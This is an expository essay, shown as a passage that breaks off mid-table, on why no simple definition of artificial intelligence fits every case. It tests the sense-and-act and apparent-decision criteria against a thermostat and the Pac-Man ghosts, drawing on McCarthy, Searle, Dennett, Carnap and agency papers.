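# Why No Simple Definition of Artificial Intelligence Fits All the Examples

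## What a definition of artificial intelligence must do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to build machines that do things people associate with minds, such as playing chess, holding a conversation or planning a route. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reports that the Oxford English Dictionary traces the name to a grant application written by John McCarthy and three colleagues in the summer of 1955. People now also use the name for the methods that came out of this research and for products that contain them, from chatbots to video game opponents.

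Nobody has produced a definition that the whole field accepts. Helmert (2024) tells students this in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a course at the University of Basel, and lists some stopgap definitions, including "AI is what AI researchers do." Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) reach the same conclusion in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, noting that definitions based on intelligence, learning, reasoning, autonomy or task performance each draw the boundary in a different place. Yet legislators have to decide which software a law covers (the European Union's AI Act has its own definition), and buyers have to judge what the label "AI" on a product means. Most people rely on a single criterion. They call a program AI because it seems to make decisions, because it behaves like a person, or because it detects something and responds.

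### One name for three things

A definition of AI must specify what it is defining, because the term refers to several things. *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes the research programme, which aims to create computer-based agents capable of complex behaviour and of reaching goals, from the methods it uses, including machine learning, search, expert systems and control engineering. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, notes that the term also names some of the field's products. Someone who asks whether the ghosts in Pac-Man "are AI" is asking whether a particular product has a particular property.

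A definition can work for one sense of "artificial intelligence" and be useless for the others. "What AI researchers do" works fairly well for the field, since we can see what they do at conferences. But it doesn't help us decide whether a thermostat is AI, and a script for filing travel expenses isn't AI just because an AI researcher wrote it. A list of techniques doesn't separate AI from other engineering. *AI as IA* points out that engineers outside AI use many of the same methods. Control engineering, for example, steers robots and also keeps chemical plants at the right temperature. Other definitions describe the field's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* observes that the best-known textbook definitions share the form "AI is the field that aims at building …". A field can aim at something for decades without building it, so stating the aim doesn't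 tell us which of the things researchers have built so far are AI.

Specialists also struggle to define artificial intelligence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Rapaport, 2020) objects that Wang set out to delimit a research area but defined only intelligence.

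### How a counterexample defeats a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) describes two notions that philosophers use to test definitions. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to fall under a term, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. A complete definition gives a condition that is both, so it covers everything the term applies to and nothing else.

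Suppose someone defines a fish as an animal that lives in the sea. The whale is a counterexample because it lives in the sea but is not a fish. Living in the sea is therefore not sufficient for being a fish, and the definition is too wide. The definition is also too narrow, because a trout in a mountain lake is a fish that does not live in the sea. This second counterexample shows that living in the sea is not necessary either. Fixing one fault does not fix the other. Adding "and breathes through gills" excludes the whale, but the definition still excludes the trout and still includes the crab, which has gills.

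A counterexample to a definition persuades only people who already agree about the case. Someone who sincerely counts whales as fish will not reject a definition of fish because it includes whales. This matters for AI because people disagree about whether a thermostat or a chess program qualifies, so citing either one may start an argument instead of ending it. The encyclopedia also cites Wittgenstein's caution that many everyday terms pick out families of things, and that a complete and unambiguous set of conditions for such terms may be too much to expect.

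### People as the yardstick

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) compare machines with people from the start of the field's founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they wanted machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans." The wording quoted most often comes from a mailing list that the organisers compiled after the 1956 workshop and that now accompanies the proposal. It describes the problem as making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving."

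That formula doesn't cover how the machine works. Applying it means imagining a person doing the same thing and asking whether that person would be called intelligent. This is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, because a person who could multiply two eight-digit numbers instantly would pass for a prodigy. The phrase about problems "now reserved for humans" has a different weakness, which is that its meaning changes over time as machines learn to solve those problems.

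Not all later definitions used humans as the standard. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's most widely known textbook, sorted eight textbook definitions by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether success means resembling humans or meeting an ideal standard of rationality.

| | Like humans | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | The program reasons the way people reason | The program draws correct conclusions from what it has |
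| **Acting** | The program does what people do | The program takes the action with the best expected result |

The cells lead to different kinds of work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built an early program called the General Problem Solver, belonged in the top left. They wanted more than correct answers, so they compared the order and timing of the program's steps with those of human subjects. A definition from Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight's 1991 textbook belongs in the bottom left. It describes AI as the study of making computers do things "at which, at the moment, people are better." Like the Dartmouth phrase, this definition depends on when it is applied.

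Russell and Norvig themselves prefer the bottom right. In *What Is AI?*, the opening section of their fourth edition, they describe the field as the study and construction of agents that do the right thing, where the objective that people give the agent settles what "right" means. (An agent, at its barest, is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them.) One of their reasons is that correct reasoning is only one route to good action. A hand that jerks back from a hot stove does the right thing with no inference at all. Another is that rationality has an exact mathematical definition, which human behaviour lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, following Russell, as

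$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E}, U)$$

Here $f$ is a rule that turns what the agent has perceived into an action, $\mathbf{E}$ is the class of environments in which it operates, $U$ is a measure that scores the outcomes, and $V$ is the average score the agent can expect. The perfectly rational agent is the $f$ with the highest $V$.

This formula sets no minimum level of difficulty. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a toaster also does the right thing when it toasts bread properly, and a toaster is plainly not an artificial intelligence. The objection shows that Russell and Norvig's formula is too broad to test whether a particular machine is an artificial intelligence. But the formula still works as an account of what a field studies and builds, because a field can have a very general theory without studying everything the theory covers.

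### The three criteria at their best

Each of the popular criteria is better supported than its critics usually allow. Take apparent decision-making. We can't observe a decision directly in a machine or a person, so we infer it from behaviour that fits the circumstances. David Poole and Alan Mackworth go further in the section *What is Artificial Intelligence?* of their textbook, where they argue that "acting intelligently is being intelligent." They compare artificial intelligence to a tsunami that people cause by exploding a bomb in the ocean, which is artificial but still a real tsunami. On this view, if a program regularly makes a sensible choice among several options, as though it were pursuing a goal, nothing about its internal workings could show that its intelligence was fake.

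Defining AI by imitation has a different attraction, because human beings are the one example of intelligence that nobody disputes. If the test is only whether a machine behaves as a person would, there is no need to list the ingredients of intelligence and defend each one. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, is the famous version. Governments have used the idea too. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes Finland's national AI programme, which in 2019 described systems that can learn and make decisions "in almost the same manner as people", combining imitation with decision-making.

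Detecting a trigger and responding to it looks like the weakest criterion for AI, but anyone who can read a program's code can check whether it does this. The criterion also has some support in the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell and Norvig's textbook starts with the simple reflex agent, which reacts only to what it currently senses, and builds up to agents that keep a model of the world, plan and learn. If simple reflex agents count as AI, then a program made of condition–action rules ("if this happens, do that") has at least some claim to count too.

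### Written rules, search and learning

Most programs that people have called AI get their behaviour from rules that someone wrote, from search, from learning, or from a mixture of these. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a small enough game to illustrate all three.

In a rule-based program for noughts and crosses, a person writes down how to play. The first rule might be to complete a line if the program has two squares in it and the third is free, the second to block an opponent who has two in a line, and the third to take the centre. The program carries out the first rule that fits. Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer and one of the four Dartmouth proposers, thought programming ordinarily worked this way. The programmer provides "a set of rules to cover each contingency" and expects the machine to follow them slavishly. Rochester hoped to get past this, but written rules became a central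 AI technique in expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-coded knowledge about one subject. *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024) records that these systems did very well within narrow fields but struggled with anything outside their programmed knowledge.

A search program needs the rules of the game but no advice on how to play well. It tries every legal move from the current position, every reply to each move, and so on until the game ends. It then works backwards to find a move after which the opponent cannot force a win. An empty tic-tac-toe board allows at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 sequences of moves, which a computer can check quickly. The Dartmouth proposal dismisses trying all possible answers in order as an inefficient way to solve a problem. In chess, a complete search is easy to specify but not feasible to run, so programmers cut it short.

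In machine learning, people supply examples and a procedure that fits the program's behaviour to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with number pairs. From the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the outputs 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the program should arrive at the function $n^2$, and can then output 36 for 6, which was not among the examples. For noughts and crosses, each pair might be a position from one of several thousand old games and the result of that game. The fitted function estimates how promising a new position is, and the program makes the move that leads to the best estimate, which may well be the centre even though nobody wrote a rule for taking it.

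All three programs could end up playing the same faultless game, and an opponent could not tell them apart. A criterion based only on behaviour must therefore treat them alike. Considering how the programs work inside can separate them, but people disagree about where to draw the line. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that requires a system to learn from data, which excludes the rule-follower and the searcher. Russell and Norvig include both, writing that some AI systems use machine learning and some do not.

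### When a definition is good enough

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem with the word "probability". He dealt with it using a method he called explication, which he introduced in a 1945 paper and explained most fully in a 1950 book. Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose, and judging the replacement by four standards, all of which are matters of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains these standards.

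*Similarity* means that the new concept should serve in most of the cases where people used the old one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to what people meant by the word. *Exactness* means that the rules for using the concept are clear enough to connect it with other well-defined concepts. Chen criticises a dictionary definition of intelligence as inexact because it relies on "understand" and "learn well", which are no clearer than the word they explain. *Fruitfulness* means that the concept helps people state general truths. *Simplicity* comes last, and is used to choose between concepts that meet the other three criteria equally well.

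Carnap's own example was the word "fish", which once covered whales in everyday use. For a sailor who used the old word, the whale fit the definition "animals that live in the sea". Zoologists excluded whales, which made their meaning less similar to everyday usage but gave them a class of animals about which they could say much more. Carnap accepted such departures ("considerable differences are permitted") and concluded that an explication is never simply right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Turing also saw the trouble with relying on usage alone. In a 1950 passage quoted by Language Log, he calls it absurd to settle whether machines can think by something like a Gallup poll.

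The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from loose wording, and that nothing is lost when they disappear. Strawson's objection has some force for AI. If someone asks whether the ghosts in Pac-Man are AI, telling them that the ghosts fall outside a statute answers a different question. The similarity standard limits this kind of substitution, but Carnap gave no figure for how much difference is too much.

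Carnap insisted on first establishing which concept is being replaced. He found that people arguing about probability were using the word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and were criticizing each other's definitions without noticing the difference. "AI" refers to at least a field, a set of techniques and a property of systems, and Carnap's method allows a separate definition for each, or several for different purposes.

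Wang applied the four standards to AI almost unchanged, asking that a definition stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. Under standards like these, a single awkward case does not necessarily rule out a definition. Someone whose definition counts a thermostat as AI can accept that result, as zoologists accepted that a whale is not a fish, but must then show what the wider concept is useful for.

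## The thermostat: sensing and acting as the criterion

A thermostat is a switch that turns a heater on and off by comparing a room's temperature with one that somebody has chosen, called the set point. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a simple model that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set point, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heater alone.

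Suppose the room starts at 17 °C. The heater comes on, keeps running as the temperature passes 19 and 20, and goes off at 21. The room then cools, and the heater stays off until the temperature is back down to 19. Without the band, the heater would click on and off at every small wobble around 20. If $T_t$ is the temperature at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the state of the heater (1 for on, 0 for off), this is everything the thermostat does:

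$$h_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T_t \le 19 \\ 0 & \text{if } T_t \ge 21 \\ h_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last line means that at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which end of the band the room's temperature reached last. So the thermostat has one bit of memory, which a mechanical model stores in the position of its switch. The other two lines are condition–action rules.

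In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. A thermostat fits this definition because it senses the room's temperature with a thermometer and acts on the room through a switch. Its actions also change what it senses next, because the heater warms the air around the thermometer. Anyone who takes sensing and acting as the criterion for AI must count the thermostat as AI. People who think it obviously isn't AI will find this criterion too broad and need a further condition to exclude it.

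### Agents and payroll programs

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, looked for further conditions of this kind, but their problem case was software. When they told people that they worked on autonomous agents, they often heard that agents "sound just like computer programs." They collected ten definitions of an agent from textbooks, companies and research groups, and tried several of them on a payroll program, which reads the hours people have worked and prints their pay cheques. They took it for granted that a payroll program is not an agent.

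Russell and Norvig's definition includes a payroll program. If the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, then reading input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had also required the environment to be complex and changing, and the agent to act autonomously to achieve the goals or tasks that people designed it for. Franklin and Graesser weren't sure that this excludes the payroll program, since it has a task. An IBM white paper described agents as software that works on a user's behalf with "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program would have that if it called itself on a certain day of the month. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings added the ability to communicate, which a payroll program might have if it came with a graphical interface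 and a primitive command language.

Other definitions excluded too much. José Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world, which rules out the payroll program and all other software, including the software agents that most of the other definitions were about. The thermostat would pass, since it heats real rooms. Brustoloni's classification of agents even starts with "regulation agents", which react to each input as it arrives and neither plan nor learn.

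Franklin and Graesser's own definition has five conditions. The table applies them to both cases.

| An autonomous agent … | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| is part of an environment | The room, which a single number describes | The office, if we stretch the word |
| senses the environment and acts on it | Measures the temperature and switches the heater | Reads hours and prints cheques |
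| does so over time | Runs without a break | Runs once, then waits for someone to call it |
| pursues its own agenda | Has one built-in aim, to keep the temperature in range | Has a built-in task, but perhaps only as somebody's instrument |
| affects what it will sense later | The heater changes the next reading | The cheques do not normally change the next batch of hours |

The payroll program fails two conditions because it does not keep running over time and its output does not affect its later input. Franklin and Graesser think most ordinary programs fail one or both. They say a spell checker run on a finished document is not an agent, but one that watches and corrects as someone types might be.

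Whether a program meets these two conditions depends on how someone has connected it and has little to do with how clever it is. Suppose an accountant leaves the payroll program running all month and adds a few lines of code that make it check the company's bank balance before each payment. Each payment lowers the balance that the program reads next, so it now meets both conditions.

The condition about an agenda is less demanding than it sounds, because Franklin and Graesser accept goals that a designer built in. Payroll software still doesn't act, according to Franklin (1997) in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, because it is an instrument of the user, as a hammer is of a carpenter. Franklin says a thermostat does act, to keep the temperature in range, but gives no reason why a householder who wants a warm room isn't using it as an instrument too.

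Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that their definition of an agent includes the thermostat. They put it at the low end of their range, with a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure". A bacterium also qualifies. They concede that the class is too large to be useful until someone adds further properties, such as learning, communicating or moving between machines. Their definition already requires every agent to have goals and to persist over time. But they explain "goal-oriented" as meaning that a system "does not simply act in response to the environment", and a thermostat only responds to its environment. By that standard it isn't an agent, and Franklin and Graesser don't say what more a goal requires.

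Russell and Norvig avoid the difficulty by treating the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that divides agents from everything else (quoted in Franklin and Graesser). An engineer can describe a thermostat by its sensor, effector and objective, and judge whether the description is useful, without deciding whether the thermostat is really an agent. This is a good defence of the word "agent", but the notion is too broad to be a criterion for AI, as is their formula for rational action, which even a toaster satisfies.

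Poole and Mackworth list thermostats among their examples of agents, between dogs and airplanes. But they define AI as the study of only those agents that are computational and act intelligently. "Computational" means that the agent's decisions break down into primitive operations that a physical device can carry out, and comparing two temperatures is such an operation. Poole and Mackworth treat intelligence as a matter of degree with several aspects. The thermostat's action suits its circumstances and its goal, but it takes no account of long-term consequences, doesn't learn, and adjusts to a new goal only when someone turns the dial. It would therefore count as slightly intelligent, and Poole and Mackworth set no minimum level of intelligence.

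### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

A definition that requires beliefs and goals would not exclude the thermostat, according to McCarthy, who helped to name the field. He argued in a 1979 paper that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. A programmer who has the complete listing of a program may still be unable to observe its state at a given moment, or may find that a simulation would take too long. Saying what the program "believes" can then be the shortest way to state what the programmer knows. For example, when a time-sharing system (a computer that divides its time among many users) won't run someone's job, the person fixing it can ask whether the system believes that the user's quota has run out, and can often check this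 with little understanding of the code.

McCarthy set conditions for ascribing beliefs to a machine, so that people would not ascribe them to everything. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with new information, and combine with the machine's goals to explain what it does. An account that uses fewer beliefs is better, so a stone gets none because it does nothing that needs explaining. A car also meets the conditions poorly, although it is more complex than a thermostat.

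Under these conditions, McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heater is on or about its own beliefs. He adds that we needn't credit it with understanding the concept "too cold", since the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language.

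McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it, and that he used the example partly as a provocation. His best argument is that thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but the same beliefs and goal describe them all. A switching rule like the one above also describes them all, without mentioning belief. An example from McCarthy's own house doesn't settle the question either. The upstairs was too hot, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken, and a plumber traced the problem to a stuck valve.

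The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) asks readers to think hard about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. Searle says he is giving no argument for his main point, which is that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. But McCarthy didn't accept that thermostats lack beliefs, so the counterexample gave him no reason to change his mind.

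Searle argues that if thermostats have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere", and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers. He also says that we naturally talk about our tools as though they had purposes of their own because they serve ours, as when we say that an automatic door knows when to open.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant to include telephones, light switches and calculators. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. A parent can tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which are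 part of the number system even though nobody needs such a system to deal with a set that has one member or none.

This answers the worry that minds would be everywhere, but it also means that whether the thermostat has beliefs depends on who is asking. Talking about what the thermostat thinks is the best way to explain the candle trick to a child, but probably not to a heating engineer. Searle, however, had insisted that the line between mental and non-mental systems can't be "just in the eye of the beholder".

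Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett (1981), tried to show in *True Believers* that belief can depend on an observer's point of view and still be a matter of fact. He describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

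Dennett points out that a lectern seems to qualify as a believer. If we say it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. He answers that the stance gives us no new predictive power here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. The stance does help us predict what people will do. Someone who overhears a phone call about bringing the boss home to dinner can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A physicist who ignored beliefs and desires would need to track an enormous number of particles to predict the same thing. Dennett says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

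The thermostat doesn't do much better than the lectern on this test. From the design stance, we predict that the heater will come on at 19 °C and go off at 21, and we are right whenever the thermostat works properly. From the intentional stance, we might say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 and believes it is at 19.5, and so predict that it will turn on the heat. That prediction is wrong if the room is cooling from 21 to 19. We could say instead that the thermostat wants to keep the room between 19 and 21, but that only restates the switching rule as a desire.

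Dennett would concede most of this. He calls the thermostat about as degenerate an example as could hold our attention, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs, and even those aren't really about heat. Attached to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that recognizes shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do, until its states can hardly be about anything except the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks we can then say that it has beliefs about heat, though it reaches that point gradually.

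Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a firmer limit, the unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs and wants only when it unifies pieces of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a simple trigger explains the behaviour. But if it gets food in many different ways, after many different sights and smells, those episodes have only getting food in common. The thermostat fails the condition because it has one kind of input and one kind of response. Bennett accepts that unity is a matter of degree but adds that some things don't qualify at all. This is the best reason anyone in this exchange gives for treating thermostats differently from animals, because it appeals to what thermostats do and not only to our reluctance to call them believers.

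### Probabilities and frames

A thermostat can be usefully described as a mechanism or as something with a goal, so it would help to have a way to compare the two descriptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. In the paper, describing a system as a device means giving a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, while describing it as an agent means giving a goal that its outputs serve.

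An observer records a series of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. For the device description, the observer considers many possible rules, asks how probable each rule makes the outputs, and takes an average, giving more weight to the rules that were more plausible beforehand. Call the result $M_d(y \mid x)$. For the agent description, the observer considers many possible goals and works out how probable the same outputs would be if they came from a roughly rational agent with each goal. The weighted average is $M_g(y \mid x)$. Before seeing any evidence, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

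$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

In the most general version, a rule that takes $\ell$ bits to write down starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter rules get more weight. The observer can weight goals in the same way. This explains why Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge". The rule "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally short. If both took 20 bits and predicted the switching equally well, the probability that the thermostat is an agent would be one half. If the goal took three bits more, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of the device, and the probability would drop to about 11 per cent.

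The result can be very different for another system that only reacts. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" fits on one line.

Orseau and colleagues tried a version of the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible device rules chose each move from the previous move and whatever lay directly ahead, giving 24 possible situations and hundreds of trillions of rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand.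 The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When it simply turned at every wall, the method classified it as a device.

The wall-following triangle is the closest of these to a thermostat, but its result is less informative than it seems. An observer might well say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, a goal the calculation could not have found because it wasn't one of the four considered. The assumptions also mattered in a trial where the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description came out far more probable than the alternative when the experimenters allowed agents to switch goals, and less probable when they didn't. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases, so in borderline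 cases the answer depends on those biases.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every judgement about agency has this problem. They take four conditions for agency, largely from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and argue that applying any of them requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

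Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on how we describe it. An agent needs a boundary, but we could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the heater. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, and whether the thermostat is depends on which causes we include in our model. It must have a goal, yet even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C behaves as if that were its goal. Finally, it must adapt. We can say that the thermostat adapts whenever it switches the heater on or off, or that it never adapts because it always follows the same rule.

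Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames for later. "Arbitrary" is too strong for their argument. They suggest we might select frames by how well they help us predict and explain, which is close to Dennett's test, and by that test attributing a goal to the broken thermostat is as useless as attributing one to the lectern. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also makes agenthood relative to choices such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, but denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer. The choices are part of specifying what we are studying, and comparisons are fair as long as we keep the choices the same. An engineer could therefore still compare a thermostat with a robot to see which is more of an agent under those choices, but someone would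 still have to decide how much agency is enough for AI.

### Adding goals, persistence or learning

Recent writers who want to exclude the thermostat often ask where its goal comes from. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so neither persistence nor returning to a preferred state is enough for agency. The paper instead requires an organization that the system regenerates from within and needs to continue existing. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise requires an agent to determine its own goals or norms. The thermostat fails because a person chooses its set point. These proposals concern agency in general, and they would be much too narrow as criteria for AI. They would exclude chess programs, because people choose a chess program's objective and the program doesn't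 have to keep itself alive.

A milder proposal is to look at what happens between sensing and acting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an agent to appraise how much a situation matters, so it classes the thermostat, which only compares a temperature with a set point, as a "delegated system". *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly objects that the thermostat has no internal process for evaluating alternatives and "merely reacts". *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) limits its notion of agency to systems that deliberate, but accepts that other fields may need other notions.

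Programs that search clearly do weigh alternatives. The AlphaGo network is a harder case, because it goes from a position to a move without trying anything out. If giving each possible move a score counts as weighing alternatives, then a thermostat that scored "on" and "off" and picked the higher one would qualify too.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a better test from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room falls to 19 °C, the thermostat closes its switch and keeps it closed as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. A chess program that searches would pass, because it works out its moves from the rules and would play differently if someone gave it new ones.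 The test gives "having a goal" a meaning that a machine can satisfy but the thermostat doesn't. But an expert system whose programmers wrote down every response would also fail, and expert systems were once a central part of AI.

Requiring persistence doesn't exclude the thermostat, which may run for decades. It does exclude the payroll program and any other program that does one job and stops. Software that examines a single X-ray, reports a likely fracture and exits doesn't keep running or affect what it senses next, so it isn't an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition. Most people would still call it AI, so a definition of AI that requires persistence is also too narrow.

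Requiring learning does exclude the thermostat described above, which never changes its rule. But very little is enough to count as learning. Franklin and Graesser describe it as changing behaviour based on previous experience. Suppose a thermostat has to get the room to 20 °C by seven in the morning. Yesterday the room took 40 minutes to warm up, so today the thermostat starts the heater at 6:20, and tomorrow it will use today's figure. It now has a goal, persistence and learning, and needs only one stored number and a subtraction. Anyone who thought the old model was obviously not AI has little reason to think differently about this one. The learning condition also excludes expert systems and chess programs that only search, both of which researchers built as AI. A defender could demand more learning than a single number, but then the learning is what makes something AI, and the definition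 no longer needs sensing and acting.

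## The ghosts in Pac-Man: apparent decisions as the criterion

Pac-Man is an arcade game that the Japanese company Namco released in July 1980. The player steers a yellow disc with a mouth through a maze and tries to eat 244 dots while four ghosts chase it. The ghosts pick turnings, cut off escape routes and sometimes break off a chase at the last moment, so they seem to make decisions in a way that, to most people, a thermostat does not. If AI is whatever seems to make decisions, the ghosts ought to qualify.

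*The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) explains in unusual detail the rules that produce this behaviour. Pittman checked them against the game's disassembled code, the machine instructions from its chips converted into a form people can read.

### How the program steers a ghost

The program divides the screen into tiles eight pixels square, 28 across and 36 down. For steering, all that matters about the position of a ghost or Pac-Man is which tile contains its centre and which way it is travelling. A ghost catches Pac-Man when both occupy the same tile, so if they swap tiles within the same sixtieth of a second, they pass through each other unharmed. Players noticed this soon after the game came out.

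Most of the time, a ghost also has a target tile. Whenever the ghost enters a new tile, the program chooses the exit that the ghost will take from the next tile on its path. It discards any exit that a wall blocks. It also discards the exit that leads back the way the ghost came, because ghosts reverse only when a change of mode forces them to. In a corridor this leaves a single exit, so the target makes no difference. At a junction, the program measures the straight-line distance to the target from the first tile beyond each remaining exit and chooses the exit with the shortest distance. It breaks ties by preferring up, then left, then down, then right.

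Let $j$ be the junction tile, $t$ the target tile and $E$ the set of permitted exits, each written as a step of one tile. The ghost's exit is then

$$d^* = \arg\min_{d \in E} \lVert j + d - t \rVert^2$$

Squaring the distances doesn't change which is shortest, and it saves working out square roots.

The target depends on which of three modes the ghost is in. In chase mode, it is usually based on Pac-Man's position. In scatter mode, each ghost has a fixed target near its own corner of the screen. The ghosts can't reach these targets, which lie outside the maze, so they circle the nearest corner until the mode changes. On the first level, the ghosts twice scatter for 7 seconds and then chase for 20. They then scatter for 5 seconds, chase for 20, scatter for 5 again, and chase until the level ends. They reverse direction at each switch.

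Frightened mode begins when Pac-Man eats one of the four large dots called energizers. The ghosts reverse, turn blue and slow down, and for a few seconds Pac-Man can eat them. They have no target in this mode. A pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value, picks a direction at each junction. If a wall blocks that direction or it would make the ghost reverse, the program tries the next one clockwise. The program resets the generator to the same starting value at each new level and after each lost life, so a player who repeats exactly the same moves will see the ghosts make the same turns. When Pac-Man eats a ghost, the ghost's eyes return to the ghosts' house in the middle of the maze, using a tile above the door as their target.

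There are a few exceptions. In two parts of the maze, ghosts can't turn upwards unless they are frightened. On the first level, the red ghost speeds up when 20 dots are left and keeps chasing Pac-Man through any remaining scatter periods.

### Four targets and a worked example

All four ghosts choose exits the same way, so their differences in chase mode come from their targets. Suppose $x$ counts tiles to the right and $y$ counts tiles down. Pac-Man has stopped against a wall at (10, 20), facing left. Blinky, the red ghost, is at (13, 16), and Clyde, the orange one, is at (15, 24).

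| Ghost | Target in chase mode | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blinky (red) | Pac-Man's tile | (10, 20) |
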